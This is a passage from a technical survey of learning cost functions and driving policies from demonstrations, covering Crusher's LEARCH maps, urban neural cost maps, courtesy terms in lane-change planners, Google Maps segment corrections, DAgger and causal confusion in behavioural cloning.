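The rejected moments can help to locate a fault. Some are mistakes by the driver, but others may be good driving that Crusher cannot copy because its perception lacks a feature or its planner cannot produce the movement. Silver and colleagues suggest giving this small set to someone who knows the whole system and might recognise the missing capability. The program can reduce hours of driving to a few moments, but a person still has to work out which component caused each one.

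### The same costs under a different planner

Crusher had a long-range planner that ignored the vehicle's turning limits, and a short-range planner that repeatedly chose from a small set of movements the vehicle could make. The team trained onboard cost functions with each planner and compared them with the hand-tuned one. The tests covered more than 150 km, with 295 trips between waypoints for each cost function. Multiplying the reported averages by the number of trips gives the number of safety stops.

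| Onboard cost function | Average commanded speed (m/s) | Average motor current (A) | Safety stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | 3.24 | 7.53 | 8 |
| Learned with the long-range planner | 3.34 | 7.11 | 16 |
| Learned with the short-range planner | 3.28 | 7.35 | 10 |
| Learned with the short-range planner, from adjusted demonstrations | 3.39 | 7.02 | 9 |

The function trained with the long-range planner doubled the number of safety stops. A planner that can turn on the spot will go around an obstacle whose cost is only slightly higher than that of the ground beside it. The real vehicle has to swerve, which takes it over more ground, so it will avoid the obstacle only if the obstacle's cost is higher still. A map that set obstacle costs too low could still look right, because the obstacles would still be brighter than their surroundings.

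An engineer therefore cannot assume that a learned objective will work with a new planner, even though being able to change planners is one attraction of an explicit objective. Some planners also assign a higher cost to crossing a cell diagonally, and many spread the cost of an obstacle over neighbouring cells to allow for the vehicle's width. LEARCH has to account for these details in the same way as the planner when it counts visits, or it will correct the wrong cells.

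For the last version in the table, the team first replaced each demonstrated path with the most similar sensible movement that the short-range planner could make. This version was significantly faster than the hand-tuned one, backed up less and put less strain on the motors. The two versions did not differ significantly in safety stops, but with only eight or nine stops each, the test could have missed a moderate difference in safety.

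### Field results and engineer time

Crusher also used cost maps that the team prepared before each test from satellite images and aerial laser scans. In two experiments, Crusher drove the same course with a learned map and with one engineers made by hand. In the second experiment, it also drove the course with no map.

| Course and prior map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost at any point |
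|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| 1, hand-made | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| 2, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| 2, hand-made | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| 2, none | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned maps, Crusher drove slightly further, but the total cost of the ground it crossed was 23% lower on the first course and 15% lower on the second. The costs in the table come from the onboard cost function, which was still hand-tuned at the time, so they gave the team a separate, though fallible, check on both maps. On the second course, the highest cost at any point was more than twice as high with the hand-made map as with no map, which suggests that a poor map can lead a vehicle onto ground its own sensors would have kept it off. However, the team ran each condition only once.

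Learned maps also took less work to make. For a site of 2 square kilometres, an engineer spent 40 minutes labelling terrain classes and training a classifier, then 20 minutes choosing a cost for each class. Drawing example paths for LEARCH took 12 minutes. The learned map also matched separate expert paths more closely, scoring 0.43 against 0.56 for the hand-made map, where 0 is a perfect match. Running LEARCH on the five terrain classes alone gave 0.52, so choosing the costs automatically helped a little, but most of the improvement came from using the original features. The classes were easier to read but left out information that the planner needed.

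For a full field test, preparing the map took one or two hours instead of one or two days. The onboard cost function took about 3 km of demonstrations and a few hours of people's time, compared with hundreds of hours of tuning. These figures exclude the research behind LEARCH, some of which a team new to the method would have to repeat on a new vehicle. *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2008) reported over 300 km of autonomous driving with the method, and by 2010 Crusher had driven more than 600 km with learned maps in tests that its sponsor monitored.

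### Neural cost maps for urban driving

Crusher's engineers still designed most of the features, but in *Watch This* (2016), Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner trained a neural network to produce a cost map directly from laser measurements. Thirteen people drove a modified golf cart for more than 120 km along footpaths and cycle lanes in Milton Keynes, England, producing over 25,000 short training paths. For each 25-centimetre cell of the map, the network received the average height of the laser points, how much their heights varied, and whether the scanners could see the cell. Training used the maximum entropy method, comparing how often the drivers and the model visited each cell and passing the difference back through the network.

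The group compared its networks with a hand-made map that treated large variations in height as obstacles. The group could not crash the cart to collect examples of bad paths, so it drew artificial collision paths and set each network's threshold to reject all of them. The hand-made map then rejected 44% of the paths that people had driven, and the best network rejected 21%. Another network's map of the same area looked smooth and convincing, but it blurred the exact positions of obstacles, and the network rejected every path at the safe threshold.

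The best network was also less affected by a misaligned laser scanner. An error of one degree could fill the hand-made map with false obstacles. In a test with misaligned data, that map rejected 97% of drivable paths, while the network rejected 53%. This tolerance is useful on a working vehicle, but it makes faults harder to locate, because a network that compensates for the error can produce a reasonable map without the false obstacles that would alert an engineer to the scanner.

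The training signal covers only places that the drivers or the planner visit. *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning* (Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner, 2016) reports that all the learned maps showed extra obstacles from about 13 metres away, which was the length of the demonstrated paths. The planner sometimes explored beyond that distance but the demonstrations never did, so the network learned to penalise distant ground. The extra obstacles were a side effect of how the group had cut up its recordings and did not correspond to objects in the street.

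Wulfmeier and colleagues improved the rest of the map by first training the network to reproduce the hand-made map in every cell, and then training it on the demonstrations. By one measure, the distance between predicted and human paths was 0.286 for the hand-made map, 0.218 for a network trained only on demonstrations, and 0.182 for the network with both kinds of training. The demonstrations also corrected mistakes in the hand-made rules. Those rules rejected gentle slopes and underpasses, where the laser points covered a large range of heights, and accepted some stairs, where they didn't. After both stages of training, the network accepted the slopes and rejected the stairs. The journal article *Large-scale cost function learning for path planning using deep inverse reinforcement learning* (2017) presents this as refining a manually designed map. In places that few drivers went near, much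 of the final map may still come from the engineers' rules, and the map doesn't show which costs came from the rules and which from the demonstrations.

### Off-road maps in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems learn from much larger areas. In *Trailblazer*, Viswanath, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) trained a network on satellite images and aerial laser scans, using a version of A* in which errors in the planned path can be used to correct the costs. They used it for long-range planning in trials linked to RACER, an off-road driving programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, but give no figures for how well it drove. *Learning Autonomy* (2025) reports an off-road planner that needs only 5 to 10 minutes of human driving to learn preferences about mud, rock and water.

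Some of the same researchers left the planner out of training in *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues, 2026), partly because training with one restricts which planners an engineer can use later. They learned from 1,130 km of GPS tracks, mostly from members of the public driving away from mapped roads and trails, and treated ground without tracks as unknown instead of bad. To test the maps, they compared heavily used routes with little-used alternatives between the same two points. On a scale from 0 to 1, a network trained on the tracks alone rated the popular routes only 0.019 higher. Tracks show which ground is passable but not which ground to avoid. LEARCH gets that information from its planner, which proposes routes the expert didn't take. Viswanath and colleagues added it through mapped roads and hand-written rules about slopes,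 sudden drops and how strongly the ground reflects laser light, which raised the difference to 0.200.

They also built a conventional cost map and tuned its weights by hand for each site. The routes it produced were on average 68 metres from the human ones, compared with 61 metres for the learned map, which used the same settings everywhere. The best hand-tuned weights differed between sites, so no single set would have suited them all.

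In field tests across four routes, a wheeled robot needed 2 operator interventions with the learned map and 14 without it. This 85% reduction shows the value of having any long-range map, because without one the robot had only a short-range planner and a direction to aim for. The learned map was compared with hand-tuned costs only on recorded data. It was too cautious where grass turned into brush, so the robot sometimes went around lightly wooded ground that a person would have driven through. Viswanath and colleagues attribute this to a lack of examples of ground that is passable but unusual.

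### What a cost map leaves out

A cost map scores places, but much of driving depends on movement and timing. The same bump may be harmless at walking pace and dangerous at speed, but a map with one number per cell gives it the same cost in both cases. *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026) describes an earlier system whose costs depend on speed, so an engineer would have to look at a separate map for each speed. An ordinary map also doesn't show preferences about sharp turns or reversing. In *Learning Preference Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots in Complex Domains*, Silver (2010) went on to learn preferences between manoeuvres as well as between kinds of terrain.

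Other people and vehicles are harder still to include. The maps in *Watch This* are static and leave out pedestrians. A driver who slows down to let someone cross is responding to where that person will be in two seconds, which a static map cannot show. Even on empty ground, the map may be out of date. The 2026 robot met a heap of sand that was not on its map. Its short-range planner stopped, the software added a patch of high cost there, and the long-range planner found a way round. The repair worked because the robot's sensors detected the sand. It applied only to that location and did not change how the cost function would score the next heap.

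A cost map also doesn't show which cells have costs backed by good evidence and which have costs that are guesses. An engineer can check by drawing the demonstrated and planned paths on top, since training corrects the costs of cells like those along the paths the most.

A cost map does not show why a cell is costly, because it gives each cell only one number. A bright patch may be water, a steep bank or a cluster of faulty laser points, and each would need a different repair. Silver and colleagues printed several feature layers beside the learned cost, including object height and the density of material at wheel level, at hull level and above the vehicle. If a patch is bright in the cost map and the wheel-level density layer but in no other layer, the engineer has a likely explanation and can test it by changing that feature and recomputing the cost. The same comparison reveals less about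 the Milton Keynes network, because its only inputs are heights and visibility. The cost of a cell in that network also depends on patterns in the surrounding cells that nobody has named.

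## Road driving and route planning: checking weights and corrections to individual road segments

A cost map leaves out movement and timing, so planners for road cars score whole trajectories, which give the car's position and speed at each moment over the next few seconds. The score is often a weighted sum of named terms, and engineers can test a term by removing it and checking whether the planner predicts real drivers less accurately. Route planners score road segments instead. Google's has hundreds of millions of learned corrections, and an engineer can look up each one on a map.

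### How a planner scores candidate trajectories

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) describe a four-step planner of this kind for city streets in *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*.

1. Generate 10 to 30 candidate trajectories, each five seconds long, by combining ten target speeds with a choice between keeping the lane and moving to a neighbouring one.
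2. For each candidate, predict how the surrounding vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians would move if the car followed it.
3. Measure each candidate's features: its departure from the speed limit, its strongest acceleration forwards and sideways, its strongest jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), the time gap to the vehicle ahead, the distance to vehicles alongside, and any predicted collisions.
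4. Multiply each feature by its weight, add up the results and choose the candidate with the lowest total cost.

In an invented example, a car is catching up with a slow van while another car approaches in the next lane. The weights are 10 for lost speed, 2 for discomfort and 5 for closeness to other cars. The last column adds a fourth term, with a weight of 4, for forcing other cars to brake.

| Candidate | Speed lost | Discomfort | Closeness | Forced braking | Cost, three terms | Cost, four terms |
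|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down behind the van | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Change lane at once | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Let the other car pass, then change | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

With three terms the planner cuts in front of the other car, and with four it waits.

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning can set these weights from demonstrations. It makes a trajectory exponentially more likely as its cost falls. Under the three-term costs, the model assigns a 53% probability to changing lane at once, which gives an average of 0.27 units of forced braking. If the recorded drivers always wait, their average is zero, and the program reduces the gap by raising the weight on forced braking. At a weight of 4, the predicted probability of waiting is 60%.

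A real driver's path rarely matches any candidate path exactly, so during training, Huang and colleagues' program treats the candidate that ends closest to the driver's actual position as the demonstration. This limits how accurate the planner can be with any set of weights. Even when the researchers gave the planner the true future movements of everyone else on the road, some error remained. They attributed it to the coarse candidates and the simplicity of a weighted sum.

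### Learned weights compared with hand-tuned ones

*Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation* (Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues, 2008) extended the Stanford group's work from helicopters to a robotic car. The car's planner used one set of cost terms to find a path across a parking lot and another to smooth it. The trade-offs between these terms normally had to be tuned carefully by hand to get good results, but the group's program inferred the trade-offs from a few demonstrated trajectories.

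Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, who also worked on Crusher, applied their method to driving styles and manoeuvres in *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration* (2012). They compared learned settings with hand-tuned ones in simulation and on a real vehicle. The learned settings gave better driving and took less of the expert's time.

In 2022, Huang and colleagues compared learned weights with weights they had tuned by hand from an expert's experience, keeping the candidate trajectories and the predictions the same. The learned weights produced trajectories significantly closer to the recorded ones, and maximum margin and maximum entropy training gave similar results. However, the test measured similarity to the recorded driving, which training had optimised directly, so it doesn't show that the learned weights were safer or more comfortable.

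The choice of demonstrations also influenced the weights. The researchers used a public dataset from Waymo, a self-driving car company, and learned the weights only from tracks labelled as the self-driving car, because these contained no aggressive or unsafe behaviour. The weights therefore describe how those cars moved, which may differ from how ordinary motorists drive.

Huang and colleagues also replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that scored the same candidates. They measured the distance between the driver's position after five seconds and the end of the closest of the planner's three top-ranked candidates. Over 2,246 test scenes, this distance averaged 2.78 metres for the weighted sum and 2.91 metres for the network. The network was slightly better at predicting the driver's speed, and the weighted sum at predicting the lane. The weighted sum, whose weights can be read,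 was therefore about as accurate as the network on this task. Much of the accuracy came from the designed features, since a network that predicted speeds and lane changes directly from the traffic scene was off by 5.66 metres.

### Testing a named term by adding and removing it

A planner that optimises only its own safety, speed and comfort can become aggressive as it gets better at predicting how people react. If the planner knows that the driver behind will brake, it can cut in. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, added a term for the inconvenience the car causes:

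courtesy cost = the larger of 0 and (other driver's cost − other driver's cost in an alternative situation)

The car receives a penalty for making the other driver worse off than in the alternative situation but no bonus for making them better off. Sun and colleagues based this on research showing that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

To find out whether human drivers behave as if they had a courtesy term, Sun and colleagues took 153 recordings of drivers changing to the left lane on Interstate 80 in California. They learned two cost functions from 100 of the recordings. Both included speed, jerk, steering rate, distance to the target lane and closeness to surrounding cars, and one also included courtesy. The cost function with courtesy fitted the training data better, but they treated this only as a sanity check, because an extra weight can improve the fit even if the term is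 meaningless. They then tested both cost functions on the other 53 lane changes. Trajectories planned with the courtesy term were closer to the drivers' own and left more space for the car behind than those planned without it.

The learned weights changed far more than an engineer might expect after the addition of one term.

| Cost function | Distance to target lane | Speed | Jerk | Steering rate | Closeness | Courtesy |
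|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without courtesy | 1.0 | 20,800 | 580 | 391 | 4.37 | none |
| With courtesy | 1.0 | 196 | 67,000 | 236 | 6.53 | 98,900 |

The features have different units, so only numbers in the same column are comparable. Adding courtesy cut the weight on speed to about a hundredth of its earlier value and raised the weight on jerk more than a hundredfold. The speed term may have partly stood in for courtesy, since a driver who keeps up speed while merging also saves the car behind from braking. An engineer who had seen only the first row might have concluded that keeping to the speed limit was one of the drivers' main concerns. Even when a test like this supports including a term, the weights on the other terms can still be misleading.

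The test also doesn't establish whether drivers leave a large gap out of consideration for the person behind or to avoid being hit. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) provides some evidence on this. Its reward function had a term for the risk from the car behind, based on how many seconds away that car was, and a separate interaction term that added up the braking a manoeuvre would force on other cars. If drivers cared only about avoiding being hit, removing the interaction term should have made little difference.

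The researchers tested this on recordings of 100 vehicles on US Highway 101. They measured the error after five seconds, as in the 2022 study, once with a separate reward function for each driver and once with one shared by all drivers.

| Version | Individual rewards, training error | Individual rewards, test error | Shared reward, training error | Shared reward, test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
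| Full model | 1.57 m | 2.07 m | 2.23 m | 2.68 m |
| Without the interaction term | 1.71 m | 2.20 m | 2.47 m | 3.41 m |
| Other cars never react | 1.53 m | 2.15 m | 2.16 m | 3.17 m |

Removing the interaction term raised the test error by 6% with individual rewards and 27% with a shared one. The 27% figure is the better evidence. For the individual rewards, the researchers cut each vehicle's track of 50 to 70 seconds into 50 five-second pieces, then randomly chose 35 for training and kept 15 for testing. These pieces total 250 seconds, so they must overlap, and many test pieces must share most of their driving with a training piece. The shared reward came from only 20 vehicles, which avoids most of this problem.

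The last row of the table shows why the test has to use separate data. In that version, the simulated cars nearby kept to their recorded paths whatever the driver did, which improved the fit to the training data but made the predictions worse in the test. Huang and colleagues suggest that when other cars never react, many reasonable manoeuvres look like crashes, so the program wrongly rules them out. An engineer who judged each change by its training error would have chosen this version over the more realistic simulation.

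### What the name of a term leaves open

To define "courtesy", Sun and colleagues had to decide what to compare the other driver's situation with. They tried three alternatives: the robot car is absent, it does everything it can to help, or it carries on as before. All three give the same result in many situations, but they differ at a simulated junction where a person wants to turn right in front of the robot car. If the comparison is with the robot car carrying on as before, the car goes first, because this leaves the person no worse off. Under the other two definitions, it slows down and lets the person turn. An engineer could not predict which would happen from the term's name and weight alone.

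Increasing the weight on courtesy revealed a gap in the objective that would not have been obvious from the formula alone. In one simulation, an obstacle blocked the robot car's lane, a human driver was approaching from the opposite direction, and a third car was waiting behind. With a high enough weight on courtesy towards the human driver, the robot car reversed to block the third car until that driver had passed. The objective did not count inconvenience to the third driver. Sun and colleagues thought this behaviour might be impractical on real roads, but useful where one person should have priority.

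Named weights also let a designer depart from the demonstrations on purpose. Sun and colleagues suggest giving courtesy more weight than human drivers do, especially when the car has no passengers. They warn that inverse reinforcement learning produces a model of human drivers, which may not be what the car should optimise.

A single set of weights may not describe any driver well. When two cars merge, a cautious driver gives way and an aggressive one goes first, and a program that fits one cost function to both learns something between their preferences. *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this on simulated trajectories from two groups with different preferences. Fitting one cost function to everybody gave an average error of 5.6 centimetres, and fitting a separate one to each of two automatically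 detected groups reduced it to about 1 centimetre. The program also extracted driving styles from recordings of real drivers at roundabouts, and these styles matched how people in a user study interpreted them.

However, individual weights can depend more on good predictions of other cars' movements than shared weights do. In 2020, Huang and colleagues replaced the recorded movements of nearby cars with a simple forecast, as a real planner would have to do. The error with individual rewards rose from 2.07 to 2.32 metres, while the error with the shared reward hardly changed, at 2.72 metres. The individual rewards were still more accurate, but they were more sensitive to the forecast, partly because most of them put high weights on the risk from other cars.

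### Fixed rules around a learned scorer

Drivers in ordinary recordings almost never crash, so the recordings show that a collision is bad enough to avoid but not how bad it is. If the program learns the collision weight from them, it keeps making the weight more negative until the model almost never predicts a collision. The final weight then depends largely on when training stops and how strongly the program penalises large weights. Huang and colleagues fixed the collision weight at −10 by hand and learned the rest, which also improved the model's accuracy.

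But other terms in the sum can outweigh a term with a large fixed weight. A rule that removes candidates before scoring avoids this problem. In the 2022 planner, the candidates include only lane changes that the road allows and target speeds up to the speed limit, so no learned weight can make the planner aim for a speed above that limit. Phan-Minh and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to safety in their planner DriveIRL. Fixed safety rules filter the candidates and a learned model scores the rest, so an engineer can check the rules without understanding the model.

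Menner, Berntorp and colleagues (2019) also wanted a more natural and personal driving style without losing the safety guarantees of conventional planning, so they fitted a motion planner to individual drivers. Those guarantees would be hard to verify for a system learned end to end. In simulations with four drivers, the learned preferences differed from one driver to another.

Rules of this kind limit the harm that a bad scorer can do, but they can't make it choose well among the remaining candidates. They also rely on other components. A filter that tests for predicted collisions, for example, can be no better than the predictions. The 2022 prediction network was unreliable for unusual plans, and sometimes predicted that other cars would drive into the planner's car instead of reacting to it. This made the planner too cautious, because it rejected those plans. A prediction that other cars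 would always make way would make the planner not cautious enough.

### Google Maps: a correction for every road segment

The planners above have only a few weights. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes a reward function with 360 million parameters. Part of this function is still easy to inspect because each of those parameters belongs to one place.

The researchers started with 110 million recorded trips for training and 10 million for validation, collected over two weeks from people using the app's navigation mode. Training and evaluation trips came from different dates. The average car trip covered 9.7 kilometres and about 100 road segments. Experts who had each spent at least five years curating routing data helped the researchers remove trips that contained loops, had poor GPS signals or were unusually long. People in navigation mode often follow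 the route on the screen, so the program may have partly learned to prefer the routes that Google's earlier planner suggested.

The reward for a road segment has two parts:

reward = neural network's score for the segment's features + correction for this segment

The features include the predicted travel time, distance, speed limit, road type, surface condition and changes of road name. The network starts from Google's existing hand-tuned scoring, which combines travel time with penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. The network has about 144,000 parameters across all regions and applies the same function to every segment in a region, so two segments in a region with identical features must get the same score.

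The correction removes this restriction by giving every segment its own number, which starts at zero and can go up or down. With 360 million free numbers, the program could in principle fit every trip using the corrections alone, without the features. To prevent this, training adds a penalty proportional to the absolute size of each correction. A correction stays at zero unless changing it would improve the fit by more than the added penalty. Most segments should therefore rely on the network, and a large correction marks a segment where many trips don't match the network's estimate.

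This penalty also limits potential shaping, because corrections that cancel out along every route do not improve the fit. But if drivers cannot leave the road between two neighbouring segments, an engineer cannot tell from the trips which segment needs the correction, even with the penalty, and may have to look a little way along the road for the cause.

The researchers required the total reward of every road segment to be zero or less, so travelling in circles could not earn reward as it did in the bicycle example.

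### How much the corrections contributed

Google counted a planned route as correct only if it matched the traveller's route exactly. Worldwide, the learned reward raised the share of correct car routes from 42.8% with hand-tuned scoring to 49.6%, a relative increase of 15.9%. The average overlap between planned and actual car routes rose less, from 69.1% to 72.1%. For two-wheelers such as mopeds and scooters, which were tested in fewer cities, the share of correct routes rose by 24.1% in relative terms.

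Before training the worldwide model, the researchers compared different forms of reward in nine metropolitan areas. The last four rows use the same training method.

| Reward | Correct car routes | Correct two-wheeler routes |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Learned weighted sum of features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
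| Segment corrections without the network | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network and segment corrections | 50.3% | 55.6% |

This repeats the courtesy test on a larger scale, adding and removing whole parts of the reward function. For cars, the neural network alone improved on the hand-tuned scoring by 3.5 percentage points, and the corrections alone by 6.5. Most of the gain therefore came from information about particular places that was missing from the features. The improvement held on dates outside the training set, so it did not come simply from memorising individual trips. But all the dates fell within the same two weeks. If roadworks closed a street for that whole period, the program could learn a penalty that looked correct in the evaluation but was wrong a month later.

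The training method mattered less. It treats the first few moves away from a recorded trip as maximum entropy does, then assumes the traveller takes the best remaining route. With the network and corrections, it got 50.3% of car routes right, compared with 50.1% for maximum entropy, 49.9% for a Bayesian method and 46.8% for a version of maximum margin planning. The paper calls the lead over the next-best method statistically significant, but the p-value was 0.051 for cars and 0.122 for two-wheelers, both above the usual 0.05 threshold.

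### Reading the list of corrections

An engineer can sort the 360 million numbers by size and look at the largest, since there are too many to read them all. The researchers did this in several regions and published three cases.

- In Nottingham, England, the map data marked a road as private property because it had a gate, so the existing scoring gave it a high cost. The gate is never closed, and the alternative was a long, narrow detour. The program learned a large positive correction that offset the cost.
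- In Spokane, Washington, the data marked a stretch of road as drivable although flexible posts blocked it. The program learned a large negative correction, which sent cars through the proper drive-through lane.
- In Syracuse, New York, the problem resembled Nottingham's, except that the road really is closed from time to time. The detour went through back roads and parking lots.

In the first two cases, the correction pointed to a false entry in the database, which an engineer can fix. Fixing it is better than leaving the correction in place, because other software may use the same entry and because the correction would keep favouring the Nottingham road even if someone began to lock the gate. The Syracuse road needs a different solution, because a single number can only make it more or less attractive on average, while the right route depends on whether the road is open that day.

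This works because the reward function keeps preferences that the features cannot explain in a separate set of corrections, each with a location and a size. A larger neural network might have fitted the same errors by adjusting thousands of shared parameters, and nobody could have found the Nottingham gate by reading those. The researchers also noticed that one data error often affects several neighbouring segments, and they suggest a penalty that groups them, which would shorten the list of corrections.

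A large correction shows where the rest of the reward function doesn't match travellers' choices, but an engineer still has to find out why. The cause may be an error in the data, a real preference that the system has no feature for, such as one for a pleasant view, or a habit of people who follow the app's directions. The three published cases are among the largest corrections in their regions, and the paper doesn't report how many of the others came from data errors. According to the paper, even after extensive cleaning of the trips, the system "will inadvertently learn some rewards which do not reflect users' true latent preferences".

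## Driving and robot policies with no explicit objective

The Google researchers found the Nottingham gate because their reward function stored a separate number for that stretch of road. A policy trained by behavioural cloning has no such number, because the driver's aims are at most implicit in its parameters. To find out why such a policy misbehaves, engineers have to change its inputs and watch what happens. They usually repair it by changing the training data, and some have added small hand-written objectives.

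### Small errors that compound

A good driver's recordings contain almost no examples of recovering from mistakes. The people who trained ALVINN kept the van in the middle of the road, so the network had no chance to learn how to steer back from the edge. Pomerleau therefore used software to shift each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and corrected the steering direction to match. Each image thus provided 14 extra examples of a van out of position. The recordings also lacked rare events. According to *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, a typical four-minute training run included few if any passing cars, and ALVINN could drive erratically when one appeared.

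Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why such gaps can lead to so many mistakes. Suppose a policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert visits. If it recovers at once from every mistake, it makes about Tε mistakes in T steps. But a mistake can lead to a situation not in the recordings, where the next action is likely to be wrong too. In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows with T²ε.

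For example, with an error rate of 0.1% per step, a policy that always recovers averages 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps. A policy that gets everything wrong after its first mistake averages about 4.9 mistakes in 100 steps and about 19 in 200. A planner with a cost function is partly protected because it can plan a new route from wherever the vehicle ends up, although the learned costs may be unreliable there.

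Ross and colleagues' repair, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the missing examples from the policy's own mistakes.

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and go back to step 2.

DAgger was tested on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space. A policy trained only on a person's laps kept falling off, however many laps it learned from, because the laps were all very similar. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got Mario stuck against an obstacle because the expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching one. DAgger's policies also got stuck at first, but then learned from the expert's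 answers how to get free.

With DAgger, the number of times the policy disagrees with the expert grows only in proportion to the number of steps, T. The total harm from those mistakes is guaranteed to grow in proportion to T only if the expert could quickly recover from any single wrong action. Quick recovery isn't always possible on a real road, and it isn't safe to put a person in every situation that a half-trained policy might cause.

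### Braking because the brake light is on

Suppose a drive lasts 1,000 video frames and the driver brakes twice, for 50 frames each time. The rule "brake if the brake light is already on" is wrong only in the 4 frames where the driver starts or stops braking, so it predicts the driver's actions with 99.6% accuracy. But a car controlled by this rule would never brake, because nothing would turn the light on.

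De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) used a similar example in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. If the camera image includes a brake light on the dashboard, a cloned policy may learn to brake in response to the light instead of a pedestrian. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that the hazard on the road causes both the braking and the light, so the two occur together in the recordings.

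The brake light was an illustration; de Haan and colleagues ran their experiments on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games, with trained programs as the experts. They gave one policy the usual inputs and a second policy the same inputs plus the expert's previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number on the screen. The second policy needed many more demonstrations to match the first, or never matched it. In Pong, it was better at predicting the expert's moves in new recordings but worse at playing the game.

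They also cited Wang and colleagues (2019), who trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without information about the car's past positions.

| Input | Prediction error on new recordings | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without past positions | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The network with less information did better on all three driving measures, although the number of collisions varied a lot. An engineer who chose between the two networks by prediction error would have picked the one that drove worse.

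Statistics from the recordings don't show which inputs the expert responded to. In a task where a small car has to climb out of a valley, the previous action was about as informative about the expert's next move as the two inputs that influenced it. Once de Haan and colleagues accounted for the previous time step, none of the three added much information about that move.

To fix this, they trained one network that could act with any subset of its inputs switched off. Each subset gives a different policy and is a hypothesis about what the expert responds to. With 30 inputs, there are over a billion subsets. Their program tested hypotheses either by letting the policies act and recording their total scores, or by finding the situations where the policies disagreed most and asking the expert what to do. It used the results to estimate how much each input helped, and kept the inputs that did.

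This method identified the true causes on the two control tasks, and it needed only tens of trial runs when the policies were allowed to act. Asking the expert also worked on those tasks, with far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds for the car and tens of thousands for a hopping robot. On the Atari games, trial runs worked but asking the expert didn't. To check which inputs the Pong program had rejected, the researchers varied those inputs and redrew the screen. The printed number changed, but the ball and paddles didn't move.

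The method depends on each input describing one thing. It performed worse when the researchers mixed the car's three inputs together. For the Atari games, they first had to train another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers. Testing by trial runs also requires a score for each run, so someone has to supply an objective. Engineers can't tell from the policy alone which of its learned behaviors are mistakes. A learned reward function can also pick up false causes, but engineers can look for them in its scores.

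### The inertia problem

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes a common case of causal confusion in simulated city driving. A car waiting at a red light is almost always still stopped a moment later. A policy that receives the car's speed as an input can therefore learn that a stopped car should stay stopped, and fail to move when the light turns green. Removing the speed input isn't a good solution, because the policy needs it to decide whether to accelerate or brake.

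More data made this *inertia problem* worse. In an empty town with unfamiliar streets and weather, a policy trained on 10 hours of driving completed 91% of its trips, and 4% ran out of time. A policy trained on 100 hours completed 55%, and 42% ran out of time. In the town used for training, both policies completed more than 96%, so testing only on familiar streets would not have revealed the problem. The extra recordings contained many more examples of waiting but not enough variety to teach the policy when to stop waiting.

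Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image. This encouraged it to use visual cues such as traffic lights and the free space ahead. The change raised the success rate in the unfamiliar empty town from 66% to 90%, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and some cars still failed to restart.

The researchers also trained two policies on identical data, changing only the random numbers used in training. One hit other vehicles more often, and the other tended to stop for no reason. An engineer who has inspected one cloned policy therefore can't assume that another trained on the same recordings will have the same faults.

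### Maps of the pixels that affect steering

Engineers can look for such faults inside the network. Pomerleau's pictures of ALVINN's weights showed detectors for painted lines on some roads and for road edges on others. But he found one fault by experiment. In *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, a Nature article republished in Scientific American, he recalled a 1991 drive when the vehicle suddenly swerved as it approached a bridge. After testing the network's responses to many images, he discovered that it had been using the grass beside the road as a guide, and the bridge had none.

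NVIDIA's PilotNet, a much larger successor, also turned camera images into steering. NVIDIA's engineers wanted to avoid dividing it into modules because, according to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), hand-designed connections between modules can lose important information. Without modules, however, they had no intermediate results to check, such as a list of detected lane markings.

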